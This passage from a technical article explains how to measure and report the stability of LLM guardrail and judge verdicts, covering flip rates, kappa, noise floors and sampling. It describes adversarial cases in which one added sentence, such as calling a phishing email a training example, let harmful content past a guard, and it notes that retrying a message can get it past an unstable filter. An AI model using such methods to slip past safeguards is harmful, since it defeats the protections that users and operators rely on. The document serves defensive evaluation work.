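Operators can also use flips to find where the policy needs work. Dianhuan Lin, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, argues in the abstract of a QCon San Francisco talk, *LLM Flip-Flops* (2026), that flips cluster where evidence is incomplete, policies are ambiguous and even experts may disagree. Lin recommends using each flip to decide whether to clarify the policy, correct a label, add a relevant past case or ask a person for feedback. The abstract gives no measurements of how much this helps.

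Copyright requests, the least stable category in *The Instability of Safety*, are a plausible example, because a rule that doesn't specify how much of a song or book a model may quote would leave many of them undecided.

An operator could run the guardrail several times on a sample of real requests, collect the texts whose verdicts changed, group them by rule, and have two people label each text independently. If the people also disagree, the rule is probably unclear. If they agree, the rule may be fine and the model, the prompt or the threshold needs correcting. In a system like the one in *Case as Judge*, the operator can correct a stored label or add a case without retraining the model or rewriting its prompt.

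The number of runs limits what this search finds. A text that the guardrail blocks nine times in ten has a 41% chance of getting different verdicts in five runs and a 65% chance in ten. The search will never find texts that the guardrail gets wrong every time, such as most of the harmless requests that Jev flagged.

### Stable verdicts can still be wrong

A guardrail can give the same wrong verdict every time, and a small change to the input can turn a stable correct verdict into a stable wrong one. Llama Guard 3 never changed its phishing verdicts on repeats, but it caught only 52 of 100 phishing emails. When Li and colleagues added one sentence saying that the email was a training example and not a real attack, it missed 62% of those 52, leaving about 20 caught. The same sentence had no effect on Jev, whose phishing verdicts were equally stable.

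*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that a judge can become more stable on exact repeats while becoming less stable under rewording, or the reverse. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev's decisions never changed on exact repeats, but 4 of 48 changed when the experimenters paraphrased the instructions.

*JevOut* shows that the remedies for instability may not catch such errors. The experimenters took 508 questions and tool choices that Jev had answered correctly and searched for natural-sounding background details that would lead it to a particular wrong answer. With up to 64 attempts per question, they succeeded on 61.4% of the full set and on 45.5% of the cases where Jev had originally given its answer a probability of at least 0.9.

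In the retest of 100 successful additions mentioned earlier, Jev gave the same wrong answer at least eight times out of ten in 97 cases, and all ten times in 93. A majority vote on those inputs would almost always return the wrong answer, and storing the verdict would preserve the error.

A review band, which sends uncertain verdicts to a person, would catch only some of the wrong ones. When Li and colleagues got seven harmful requests past Jev by adding a sentence, Jev's confidence was below 0.7 each time, so reviewing verdicts below that level would have caught all seven. But in *JevOut*, the search found additions that gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 0.7 for 229 of the 508 questions. These were not safety decisions, but they show that Jev can be consistent, confident and wrong about the same input.

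## How to test and report verdict stability

To find out whether a remedy works, an operator has to measure verdict stability before and after applying it. Researchers use several measures and sometimes give the same name to different ones. The same set of verdicts can have a "flip rate" of 2%, 4% or 10%, depending on the definition.

### The measures on one example

Suppose an operator sends 100 inputs through a guardrail five times each. The five verdicts agree on 90 inputs. On each of the other 10, one verdict differs from the other four.

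Five runs form 10 pairs. When one run differs from the rest, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, so each unstable input has a flip rate of 40%. The average flip rate over all 100 inputs is 4%.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Pairs of runs that disagree | 4% |
| Any-change rate | Inputs with at least one different verdict | 10% |
| Total agreement rate | Inputs with the same verdict in every run | 90% |
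| Minority rate | Runs that differ from the input's most common verdict | 2% |
| Mean stability index | Runs that match the input's most common verdict | 0.98 |
| Conditional flip rate | Pairs that disagree, among inputs that changed | 40% |

The stability index comes from *The Instability of Safety*, which calls the any-change rate the "flip rate". Yagubyan uses "flip rate" for the minority rate.

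In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) introduced the total agreement rate, the share of questions on which all of a model's runs agree. One version compares the model's exact text, and the other compares the answer that code extracts from it. They ran five models ten times each at temperature 0. On one set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 95.2% of questions, but it never produced the same text in all ten. For a guardrail, the extracted answer is the verdict, so the answer version measures verdict stability. The text version matters to auditors who compare logged explanations.

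They also counted how many questions a model got right in every run. On college mathematics, GPT-4o's median accuracy was 69%, but it got only 44% of questions right in all ten runs. A guardrail test can likewise count the harmful texts a filter blocks in every run. If a filter blocks 69% of harmful texts on average but only 44% in every run, an attacker who retries can get more than half through.

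The any-change rate rises with the number of runs, N, because each run is another chance for a different verdict. For an input with block probability q, the chance of at least one change is 1 − q^N − (1 − q)^N. With q = 0.05, the two rates are:

| Runs | Expected flip rate | Any-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 23% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 40% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 64% |

The stability index also depends on N. An input with q = 0.5 has an expected index of 0.75 with two runs, 0.69 with five and 0.59 with 20, so a guardrail looks steadier when tested with fewer runs. The expected flip rate is the same for any number of runs, which makes it the best main measure.

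Ayyagari recommends splitting the flip rate into the any-change rate and the conditional flip rate. The flip rate is the product of the two, which in the example is 10% × 40% = 4%. On the same set of answer comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 5%, but the conditional rate was between 34% and 40% for every judge, so the judges differed mainly in how many inputs got different verdicts across runs. The conditional rate depends on the number of runs, N. If the inputs' block probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the conditional rate is 50% for five runs and 41% for ten.

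### Correcting for chance agreement

A guardrail that blocks very little will agree with itself most of the time even if its blocks are random. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two runs would agree if each kept its overall block rate but assigned its verdicts to inputs at random. Cohen's kappa compares two runs and uses each run's own block rate. Fleiss' kappa handles more runs and pools their block rates. If b is the pooled block rate and there are two possible verdicts, Fleiss' kappa is

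κ = 1 − flip rate / (2b(1 − b)).

In the example, the flip rate is 4%. If half of all verdicts are blocks, kappa is 1 − 0.04/0.5 = 0.92, which is close to perfect agreement. Suppose instead that the 90 stable inputs always pass and each of the other 10 gets one block in five runs, so no input is blocked twice. The flip rate is still 4%, but only 2% of verdicts are blocks, and kappa is about −0.02.

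In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) ran 12 judge models five times at temperature 0 and found agreement of at least 95.54%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was close to this figure, so they concluded that the correction was unnecessary. But their test sets contained similar numbers of acceptable and unacceptable texts, whereas most real traffic is harmless. With 95.54% agreement, kappa would be about 0.91 at a block rate of 50%, but only 0.23 at 3%.

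Some researchers consider ordinary kappa too harsh when one label is rare. For this reason, *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026), a study of child welfare records, adds a prevalence-adjusted kappa when it compares a model's labels with human experts' labels. With two labels, the adjusted kappa equals 1 minus twice the flip rate. It is 0.92 in both versions of the example, so it would hide that no block recurs. Reporting ordinary kappa with the block rate is more informative.

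Kappa between runs can't detect consistent mistakes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always picked the first of two answers would give the same verdicts on every run.

### How overall scores hide changes

Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall score, as in the earlier F1 example. In Khatri's study of probes, changes in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

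*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows the same effect with an LLM judge. Using the public test Arena-Hard, Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare a fixed answer from GPT-4.1 mini with one from o3-mini for each of 500 coding and mathematics prompts. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini. The judge's model version was fixed, and its temperature was set to 0.

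Yorke ran the default setup three times on one day in October 2026. GPT-4.1 mini's overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but on average 21.2% of outcomes differed between two runs (95% interval 18.4 to 24.1%). Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favor of o3-mini.

GPT-4.1 mini scored above 50 every time, so the comparison between the two models was stable. Its place on a leaderboard of 28 models was less stable. It came 11th, 7th and 11th under Arena-Hard's own scoring, because several models scored within about two points of each other. Ayyagari found steadier rankings with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The top one, top three and top five each contained the same models in all ten runs. An evaluator can therefore often trust a ranking from one run, but can't rely on one run for the verdict on a particular text.

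The 21.2% is not a typical flip rate for guardrails, because Yorke chose two closely matched models, each outcome depended on two calls, and most changes were into or out of a tie. The winner changed from one model to the other in only 2.0% of cases. A guardrail with a review verdict needs the same distinction between partial changes and full reversals, because a change from allow to review affects a user differently from a change from allow to block.

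### Measuring the noise floor

An experimenter needs to know how often verdicts flip when the same input is repeated unchanged (the noise floor) to judge the effect of a translation, an attack or a new prompt. The LLM judges that Li and colleagues tested had noise floors of up to 8.6%. If 5% of verdicts changed under an attack on a judge with that noise floor, the attack might have had no effect.

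In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) built this control into LinguaGuardBench, a test of whether guards for AI agents change their verdicts when the user's request is in another language. Each of its 1,220 steps contains a user request, the agent's history and a proposed tool call. The researchers translated only the request and left every other byte unchanged.

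They also ran a placebo, which was the English request with a space added at the end and any double spaces reduced to one. They ran the cloud-hosted guards three times on every step at temperature 0, and their self-hosted guards once. The placebo-adjusted flip rate is the share of verdicts that changed under translation minus the share that changed under the placebo.

The placebo changed none of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts, 1.7% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 6.1% of GLM 5.2's and 12.7% of gpt-oss-120b's. Some guards look much more sensitive to language than they are until their placebo rate is subtracted. Translating requests into German changed 6.6% of GLM 5.2's verdicts and 2.5% of those of Safiron, a guard built for agents. Subtracting the placebo rates leaves 0.5 and 2.1 percentage points, so Safiron was more sensitive to the translation than GLM 5.2.

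The placebo rate combines ordinary noise with sensitivity to a trivial edit, because even an extra space can change the tokens the model reads. *Jagged Judges* showed with random strings that such edits can matter. Comparing the three repeats of the hosted guards could separate the two effects. Demirkiran and Ernstberger mention a repeat-to-repeat flip rate, but their tables give only the placebo rate. They released all 489,000 verdicts, so others should be able to calculate the repeat-to-repeat rate for those guards. This isn't possible for guards that ran only once, such as TS-Guard, which had a placebo rate of 4.5%.

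A test should therefore include both identical repeats, which measure the noise floor, and a placebo control, which shows how much any small edit adds to it.

### Subtracting the noise

Subtracting only the original version's noise can hide a real effect. Suppose a guard blocks a text half the time in English and always in Turkish. An English run and a Turkish run disagree 50% of the time, but so do two English runs. The difference is zero, even though translation doubled the block probability.

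Yorke avoids this by subtracting the average of both versions' own flip rates. Let q₁ and q₂ be the block probabilities before and after the change. One run of each version disagrees with probability q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁). The average of their own flip rates is q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

excess disagreement = (q₁ − q₂)².

The excess is 0.25 for the Turkish example. It is zero only if the block probability is the same in both versions, and a negative estimate can only come from sampling error. Because the excess is the square of the change in block probability, it looks small for modest shifts, and a change from 0.5 to 0.6 produces an excess of only 0.01.

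When Yorke changed the judge's instructions to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from the default setup's. But when each setup was rerun unchanged, 21.2% and 19.3% of outcomes differed. The new instructions therefore produced only 6.7 points more disagreement than the average rerun, which means about three-quarters of the apparent effect was noise.

Each version needs its own repeats because noise can vary greatly between versions. Yorke's setups that required reasoning before the verdict had repeat rates of 17.7 to 21.2%, compared with 2.0 to 7.0% for those that required only a label. Some of the label-only setups also dropped other instructions, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The default setup also returned more ties without reasoning (43.5%) than with it (18.5%).

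### Choosing the inputs

An operator needs two sets of inputs. A random sample of real traffic shows how often users will get an unstable verdict. A set of texts that score near the threshold produces many more flipped verdicts, which makes it easier to compare causes and remedies.

The two sets need separate results because their flip rates can differ widely. In Yorke's default setup, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun when the judge had rated the two answers as equal, compared with about 5% when it had strongly preferred one. A tester could get almost any figure in between for a combined result by changing the mix of the two sets.

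If the operator knows how common near-threshold texts are, they can combine the two results into an overall flip rate. For example, if these texts make up 2% of traffic and have a flip rate of 30%, and the rest have a flip rate of 0.1%, the overall rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.7%.

The runs used to choose the near-threshold texts should not count toward their flip rate, because picking texts whose verdicts changed and then counting those same changes will make the rate too high. Yorke measured each prompt's margin in a separate run for this reason. If a guardrail returns no score, the operator can use a few preliminary runs to find texts with mixed verdicts, then measure their flip rate using only new runs.

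Some operators may already have repeat data. In the child welfare study, about 15,000 records appeared in two data extracts, so the model had labeled each of them twice. A guardrail's logs may also contain repeated messages, which would show how it behaves under real conditions. The operator would first need to exclude cached verdicts.

### Varying one cause at a time

The test should first establish whether the model received the same input. If the operator logs a hash of every assembled prompt, differing hashes for the same text reveal a problem in the code before the model. The operator can then change one condition at a time:

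| Condition to change | What to hold fixed | Likely cause if flips increase |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to the normal setting | Process and server load | Random sampling |
| Amount of other traffic | Temperature 0, same process | Batching |
| Process, by restarting the service | Temperature 0, same load | Random ordering |
| Time limit, from generous to normal | Temperature and load | Timeouts |
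| Day | All known settings | Changes by the provider |

Atil and colleagues used this approach when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own processors without the usual techniques for serving many users quickly. The outputs became repeatable, which suggests that the serving system caused the variation they had seen on hosted services.

Repeats should also cover different processes, levels of load and days. The operator can use the same formula for excess disagreement to compare pairs of runs from the same hour with pairs from different hours. If the pairs from different hours disagree more, the block probability varies over time. Alternating between conditions helps, because a tester who runs all the quiet tests on Monday and all the busy ones on Tuesday can't distinguish the effect of load from that of a version change.

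A longer gap between runs doesn't always increase the flip rate. Yorke ran the default setup in May and again in August 2026 without fixing the model version, and about 19% of outcomes differed, roughly the same share as between runs on a single day in October. This comparison covers only one pair of runs with one judge.

The operator also has to prevent caching. Ayyagari did not turn it off and therefore treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds. Some of Claude Haiku 4.5's apparent steadiness could come from cached replies. If a service has no setting to disable caching, adding a random string to each prompt usually prevents cached replies, but the repeated prompts are then no longer identical.

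Finally, the test should count the action the guardrail takes when an answer is unreadable. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, code could not read about 24% of one judge's answers. Requiring a fixed output format nearly eliminated these failures.

### Confidence intervals and sample size

Several runs on one input are not independent evidence about other inputs. To calculate a 95% confidence interval for the flip rate, the tester should therefore draw inputs at random with replacement, keep all the runs for each input together, and recalculate the rate. After repeating this thousands of times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

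In the worked example, 40 of the 1,000 pairs of runs disagree. Treating the pairs as independent gives an interval of about 2.8 to 5.2%. Resampling by input gives about 2.0 to 6.4%, nearly twice as wide.

Inputs that share material may also need to be resampled together. LinguaGuardBench's 1,220 steps come from only 58 user requests, and translating one of those requests into Turkish raised the share of its steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger resampled by agent session (589 in total) and acknowledge that their intervals are probably too narrow, so resampling by request would be safer.

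The best number of runs per input depends on the purpose. For an overall flip rate, two runs on each of 250 inputs would be about as precise as the example's five runs on each of 100, using the same 500 calls, and would cover more kinds of text. More runs per input give a better estimate of each input's q.

*The Instability of Safety* measured how many replies from Llama 3.1 8B were needed to find its usual response to a harmful request, defined as the most common label among 20 replies at four temperatures. One reply matched that label 92.5% of the time, three matched it 95.1% and ten matched it 97.8%. At temperature 0, one reply matched the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time.

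These figures are somewhat optimistic because the smaller samples came from the same replies that set the standard. They also apply to finding the usual label, not to detecting instability. If a model refuses a request 18 times in 20, three replies will normally show that it usually refuses but will often miss the exceptions. Yagubyan found that reliability improved little after about 20 runs.

Zero flips do not prove that a verdict is stable. If n independent runs on one text all give the same verdict, the chance of a different verdict could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence:

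| Runs with no change | Highest plausible chance of a different verdict |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A harmful text that a guardrail blocks 100 times in a row could still have a 3% chance of passing on each attempt. At that rate, someone who submitted it 20 times would have about a 45% chance of getting it through at least once. To show that the chance over 20 attempts is below 5%, a tester would need nearly 1,200 blocks in a row.

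When measuring a whole test set, adding inputs is more useful than running the same inputs more times. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 calls and sees no verdict changes. If they sent 500 inputs twice each, the overall flip rate is probably below 0.6%. If they sent 100 inputs ten times each, about 3% of all inputs could still be highly unstable even though none appeared in the sample, and the overall flip rate could be 1.5%. Both limits assume that the inputs are a random sample and that conditions during the test were typical.

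### The direction of changes

A test should count changes from block to allow separately from changes from allow to block. Between runs under identical conditions, the two kinds of change should be about equally common, because the runs are interchangeable. Yorke's split of 56 to 49 is well within the range expected by chance. A clear imbalance between an earlier run and a later one would suggest that the model or its conditions had changed.

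The totals should also be separate for harmful and harmless texts, because a guard with a lower flip rate can still have the more dangerous change. In LinguaGuardBench, translation into German changed 8.0% of the verdicts of ShieldAgent, another guard built for agents. Most of this was an improvement, since its rate of false blocks fell by 7.6 points and it caught about as many attacks as before. Translation into Amharic changed only 3.9% of Nemotron Nano 9B's verdicts, but the share of attacks it caught fell by 7.4 points.

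Reports should also give changes from block to allow as a share of blocked texts. If a guardrail blocks 2% of traffic and has a flip rate of 1%, about 0.5% of all texts change from block to allow between two runs. That is a quarter of the blocked texts, so about one blocked user in four could get through by sending the same message again.

### What a report should state

- The guardrail's version, prompt template, thresholds, temperature and seed, and the hardware and serving mode if known.
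- The source and number of inputs, the share that are harmful, and how the testers chose the near-threshold set.
- The number of runs per input, the days, processes and loads they covered, and whether caching was off.
- The flip rate for ordinary and near-threshold inputs separately, with intervals from resampling by input.
- The any-change rate, always with the number of runs.
- The block rate, and the changes in each direction for harmful and harmless texts.
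- The number of timeouts and unreadable answers, and the action the guardrail took after each.
- The noise floor of both versions in any comparison.
- Every individual verdict, where privacy allows, so that others can calculate the measures they need.
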